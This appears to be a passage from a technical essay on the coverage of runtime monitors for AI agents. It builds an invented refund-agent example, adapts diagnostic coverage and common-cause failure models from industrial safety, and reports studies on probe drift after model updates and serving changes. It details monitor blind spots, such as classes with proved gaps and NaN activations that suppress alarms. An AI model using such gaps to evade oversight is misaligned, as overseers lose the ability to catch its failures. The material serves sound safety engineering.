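*Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) measured a similar overlap between two agents in a triage system, using 82,332 cases. One agent was wrong in 19.3% of cases and the other in 19.7%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 3.8% of cases, but both were wrong in 13.4%. The agents agreed on 57% of the cases that the system got wrong, so a reviewer who checked only disagreements would have missed those errors. This overlap doesn't prove a shared coverage gap, because the same cases may be hard for both agents, and better training might help.

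### A coverage table for a refund agent

A coverage table lists what each monitor can detect. The example here is an invented agent that reads a customer's message, the order record and the refund policy, then writes out its reasoning. The agent's last token is either "refund" or "refuse", and payment software acts on that token.

Three monitors take a reading just before the software draws that token:

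- The attention statistic is the total attention on the policy, over all heads and layers.
- The probe reads the hidden vector at layer 20. Its training data were examples of hidden commands and wrong decisions.
- The anomaly score is the Mahalanobis distance of the last layer's vector from trusted runs.

Each monitor has a false alarm rate of 1%. The percentages in the table are invented detection rates.

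| Failure class | Attention statistic | Probe | Anomaly score | Assumption or evidence | Check outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent applies the wrong rule | Measured, 4% | Measured, 55% | Measured, 3% | 1,000 matched pairs | |
| An email contains a hidden command | Measured, 60% | Measured, 85% | Measured, 40% | 300 attacks of known types | |
| A bug corrupts the last layer's value vectors at the final token | Proved gap | Proved gap | Measured, 75% | The bug shares no cause with earlier activations; 100 simulated bugs | |
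| The policy has changed since the supplied copy | Proved gap | Proved gap | Proved gap | The same inputs are equally common with current and outdated copies | Look up the live policy |
| The payment software sends the wrong amount | Proved gap | Proved gap | Proved gap | The fault shares no cause with the activations | Compare each payment with the order |
| The model relies on a false rule it learned in training | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No test runs exist | Review a random sample of decisions |

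The third row shows why the table needs a cell for each monitor. The bug does not affect the inputs to the attention statistic or the probe, but the anomaly score reads the result of the corrupted step.

More training will not help with the outdated policy or the wrong payment. The shop needs the outside checks to catch these failures and measure how often they occur. An "unknown" entry means that new tests are needed. Until someone runs them, it is safest to assume that the monitors miss every failure in that class.

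### Diagnostic coverage

Safety engineers already have a measure for the overall share of failures that a system detects. Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2010), in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, take the definition of diagnostic coverage from the industrial safety standard IEC 61508. It is the rate of dangerous failures that automatic self-tests detect, divided by the rate of all dangerous failures:

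$$DC=\frac{\lambda_{DD}}{\lambda_D}=\sum_i w_i\,d_i .$$

The sum is the same ratio written for separate failure classes, where $w_i$ is a class's share of all dangerous failures and $d_i$ is its detection rate. For the refund agent, suppose the engineer measures how often at least one of the three monitors raises an alarm:

| Failure class | Share of failures | Flagged by at least one monitor |
|---|---|---|
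| Wrong rule | 30% | 57% |
| Hidden command | 20% | 91% |
| Corrupted value vectors | 5% | 76% |
| Outdated policy | 20% | Chance alarms only |
| Wrong payment | 15% | Chance alarms only |
| False rule learned in training | 10% | Unknown |

Without chance alarms, the first three classes contribute $0.171+0.182+0.038=39.1\%$. The unknown class could add anything from 0 to 10 points, so diagnostic coverage is between 39% and 49%. A test set with only the first three classes, in the same proportions, would have given a coverage of 71%.

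Hauge and colleagues warn that equipment makers often exaggerate reliability, and that predictions assuming near-perfect operating conditions can put failure rates at a tenth or less of those observed in practice. They attribute this partly to optimistic estimates of diagnostic coverage. They also describe failures that regular tests can't reveal, such as a valve that closes during a test but lacks the force to close against high pressure. The test attacks on the refund agent have a similar weakness, because a monitor that catches known types of hidden command may miss a new type.

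*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) applies diagnostic coverage to AI under ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars. It argues that a runtime monitor can provide the necessary coverage even when the AI component fails without an error message. That argument needs evidence for each failure class, because a monitor can detect one class well and have a proved gap for another.

### Failures with a common cause

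The IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) defines common-cause failures as multiple component failures "from shared root causes". A handbook from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, describes a simple way to calculate their effect, the beta-factor model. It splits a component's failure probability $Q$ into an independent part $(1-\beta)Q$ and a part $\beta Q$ that makes all the components fail together. The chance that both of two components fail is then approximately

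$$\beta Q+\bigl((1-\beta)Q\bigr)^2 .$$

In the two-monitor example, each monitor's miss rate $Q$ is 0.2, and 15 of those 20 percentage points are shared, so $\beta$ is 0.75. The formula gives a joint miss rate of 15.25%, close to the 15.3% above. The error rates in *Harnessing Disagreement* correspond to a $\beta$ of about two thirds.

The NRC handbook lists four factors that can make components fail together: service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance. It notes that components from different manufacturers can still share a design. At the Sequoyah nuclear plant in 1998, motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps both failed because of their packing, a part both kinds used. Similarly, a probe and an anomaly score may look like different methods but read the same layer or rely on the same team's judgement about which runs are sound.

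### Wording the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes this definition from existing safety engineering practice. It criticizes AI safety cases that concentrate on the decision to deploy, because engineers in other industries maintain a safety case from the start of development until the system is retired. It also objects to a published example that offers evidence for the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

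In a coverage claim, the argument has to explain why the test failures resemble real ones and why the premises of each proof hold. For the refund agent, the statement might read:

> At a combined false alarm rate of at most 3%, the monitors flag 57% of wrong-rule decisions (95% confidence interval 54–60%), 91% of hidden commands of known types (87–94%) and 76% of simulated value-vector bugs (67–83%). They cannot detect outdated policy copies or wrong payments, which are covered by the live policy lookup and the payment check. We do not know how well the monitors detect false rules learned in training, so we count those failures as not covered by them. This statement applies to the current model, prompt, monitors and serving configuration. It expires when any of these changes, and on 1 June at the latest.

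*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) provides a checklist for challenging such a document. The checklist includes whether the developer looked for evidence against the claim, kept key terms consistent and made sure that separate safety cases don't rest on incompatible assumptions. The last point matters here because the payment check belongs to different software. If that software's safety case assumes that the AI monitors catch wrong payments, neither safety case covers those payments.

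### Monitors after a model update

A monitor's coverage can change when the underlying model changes, even if the monitor stays the same. Shire and Kim set probes for harmful prompts to flag 1% of harmless ones, then replaced the model and kept the probe and threshold fixed. When they replaced a base version of Mistral 7B with its instruction-tuned version, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. When they updated the instruction-tuned model from version 0.1 to 0.2, the detection rate fell from 73.8% to 36.5%.

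AUROC barely moved in either case, changing by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 main tests. This can happen when an update shifts all the scores by the same amount. Suppose sound runs' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update adds 1.3 to every score, the same threshold flags about 15% of sound runs, but every failing run keeps its rank.

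The false alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine tests, most of which replaced a base model with an instruction-tuned one. In the other nine, mostly updates to instruction-tuned models, the rate at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. Shire and Kim caution that the two groups also differed in how the model received its prompts, so the type of update may not explain the difference in false alarms.

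A developer can check for this problem without new labels by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and counting the alarms. Across all layers tested in the first group, this count identified 93.6% of the cases in which the false alarm rate had doubled or halved, while a rule based on AUROC identified 1.9%. In all nine tests, resetting the threshold on the stored prompts brought the false alarm rate back to within 2% of its target, on average. The reset didn't always restore detection, and measuring any lost detection requires labelled failures. In the Mistral example with the largest rise in false alarms, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after the reset.

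Larger changes can also damage the ranking. Duan found that AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 1.9% of tests after quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, and in 43% to 54% after fine-tuning. In a sample of 42 tests, probes retrained on the new activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the information was usually still present, and the loss came mostly from the old probes no longer reading it correctly.

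Duan's label-free repair maps the new activations back to the old ones. It fixed all 111 cases that needed repair, by a criterion based on AUROC. Shire and Kim tried two versions of this kind of repair, and both preserved AUROC in every case. But with one version, the false alarm rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 models and updates tested. A developer should therefore measure alarm rates as well as AUROC after a repair.

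### The same model on different hardware settings

Coverage can also vary when the model's weights stay the same, because batch size affects rounding. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) compares the verdicts of 768 probes, trained on three models, under different batch sizes and levels of numerical precision.

Between the two runs, 0.076% of verdicts changed for probes that read the end of the prompt, and 2.8% changed for probes that read the 20th generated token. Most of the changes at the 20th token came from rounding differences that altered the generated text. Where the two runs produced different text, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with 0.15% where the recorded tokens matched.

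Most of these changes did not show up in overall accuracy, which moved by only 0.31 percentage points at the 20th token because about as many verdicts changed in one direction as in the other. Khatri therefore recommends reporting how often individual verdicts agree and stating the serving configuration. The probes classified film reviews and spam, and Khatri expects safety monitors with very low false alarm rates to be affected more.

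In one configuration, Gemma 3 4B produced numbers too large for a 16-bit format, and most of its stored activations became "not a number". In most programming languages, comparing such a value with a threshold returns false, so a simple monitor would never raise an alarm. The monitoring software has to treat the value as an error.

### When each entry expires

A measurement of coverage is valid only until there is any change to the model, the monitor or the way the software serves them. It can also become invalid when users or attackers change their behaviour. A proof of a gap remains valid as long as its premises hold, which may be much longer.

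The refund agent's gap for outdated policies doesn't depend on the model's weights, so retraining never closes it. It closes if the shop adds the date of the last policy check to the prompt and that date differs between current and outdated copies. Retraining doesn't close the gap for wrong payments either, but a monitor that keeps reading after the agent receives a payment receipt may be able to detect the error. For the value-vector bug, moving the probe from layer 20 to the last layer would invalidate the proof for the probe, so the engineer would have to measure the probe's coverage.
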